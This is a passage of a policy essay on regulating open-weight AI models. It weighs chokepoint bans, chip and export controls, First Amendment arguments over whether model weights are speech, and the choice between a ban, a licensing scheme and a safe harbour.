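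MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous model could work because most people would need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a company like Amazon to run them, and both are subject to American law. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide "in minutes", so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares this to saying that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and says gun laws still improve public safety.

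The comparison is fair for careless or unskilled attackers, whom a little inconvenience may put off. It works less well for determined ones. Models, unlike guns, can be copied quickly and for free, and most of the ARTEX control panels seen online appeared after the program was no longer on GitHub. The biggest models need powerful hardware, which makes cloud providers a useful place to check for them, but Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. A cloud provider would also have to inspect its customers' files to catch a renamed copy, which would reduce some of the privacy that makes open models attractive.

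**Public purchasing.** The Record reported that the House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This could protect the government against hidden faults in a model, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using the same model against the government.

**Export controls on weights.** Anyone in the world can download weights from a public website, so a licence to export them is in effect a licence to publish them. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 exempted published weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes it. The department abandoned the whole rule that May. Weights that are already public are plainly not a useful point of control, but Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks from open weights if, and only if, they are applied at the right chokepoints.

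Chip controls can affect foreign developers that ignore American safety rules. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A week after the rule took effect, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing.

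A rough calculation shows what that might be worth. Suppose each release trails the closed frontier by L months on the day it comes out, and releases come T months apart. Some closed-model capabilities are matched after L months, but those that just missed one release have to wait for the next. The average lag is

L + T / 2

If L is 4.5 months, moving from a release every six months to one a year raises the average from 7.5 to 10.5 months. In the earlier patching example, three extra months cut the share of exposed office computers from 25 per cent to 3 per cent. The gain would be smaller if other Chinese developers filled the gaps between Moonshot's releases, and larger if a shortage of chips also made each release weaker.

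However, chip controls delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and they do nothing about a dangerous model from Meta. A crackdown on distillation has a similar purpose. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. Microsoft and the other signatories warned lawmakers not to confuse distillation, an ordinary training technique, with theft.

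### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. No court has settled whether weights count as speech, and the answer would determine how strong a justification the government needs for the law.

The usual starting point is a 1990s case in which the State Department, under its export rules, refused to let a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court held that the source code was protected as speech, because programmers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, but other courts adopted the reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that encryption source code was protected. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another agreed that code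 for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a judge's ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the code did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fall outside this reasoning because, unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that nobody can read and understand, and their main purpose is to make a machine do something. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who posts weights as a protest against regulation. He also accepts that users may have a right to run models, but thought in 2024 that few needed the weights to do so. This last point has weakened as more businesses have built on downloaded models.

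Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. Paradis argues that a language model encodes a vast collection of human writing, which its developer has selected and weighted, and that the Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech. Paradis also argues that it shouldn't matter that people can't read a model in raw form, since a digital photograph is also just numbers until software decodes it. If Paradis is right, a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling interest and tailor the law narrowly to it. Paradis notes that laws protecting national security sometimes pass this test.

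The photograph comparison seems weaker than Paradis suggests, because decoding a photograph recovers the picture somebody took, while running a model produces text that nobody wrote. Still, whether the First Amendment protects weights is unsettled, and lawmakers shouldn't count on winning that argument. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* supports regulation, but it doesn't claim that weights have no First Amendment dimension at all. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they class limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which lets an official block publication in advance. American courts are particularly suspicious of such powers.

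Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly concludes that a licensing scheme should have First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, suggests what those would be. Under that ruling, the censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor then had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the speaker.

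The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders look vulnerable under those rules because they can last for months and the developer has to go to court to challenge them. Anthropic's draft would be safer, since the government has to persuade a judge first. A scheme could combine the two by letting an official delay publication for a few weeks while the government applies to a court. A limit triggered by a model's measured ability to break into networks would also be easier to defend as narrowly tailored than one triggered by training compute, which would catch harmless models too.

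### A ban, a licence or a safe harbour

A ban on all open-weight models would be the simplest rule but the hardest to justify, because it would remove the benefits of thousands of harmless models. Neither the letter's signatories nor Amodei wants one. A ban on Chinese models alone would not stop attackers abroad from using them. Brookings compares it to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice in the United States while Chinese makers won markets elsewhere.

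Under a licensing system, a developer would need approval before publishing a model above some level of capability. Of the three options, only this one could stop a dangerous release and still allow the rest. It needs a good test, quick decisions and officials whom developers can trust to be impartial, and it would favour the largest companies unless the government helped smaller ones pay for testing. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, to comply with safety rules. That would give Moonshot a reason to submit its models if it valued American customers more than the freedom to publish.

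A safe harbour gives legal protection to companies that choose to meet certain conditions. Leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, they would get it if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. American businesses could then plan around those releases instead of starting with Qwen or DeepSeek.

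A safe harbour is a promising answer to displacement because it would increase the supply of tested models, but it would not stop a developer from ignoring it and publishing a dangerous model. A legislature could use a safe harbour to encourage releases below a danger threshold and require a licence for releases above it, using the same independent tests for both.

A developer in Beijing that doesn't need the American market could disregard all three. MacCarthy and Amodei conclude that the Chinese government would have to take part. MacCarthy points to existing cooperation against online scam centres and talks on AI safety that the two countries planned to begin in September. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too.
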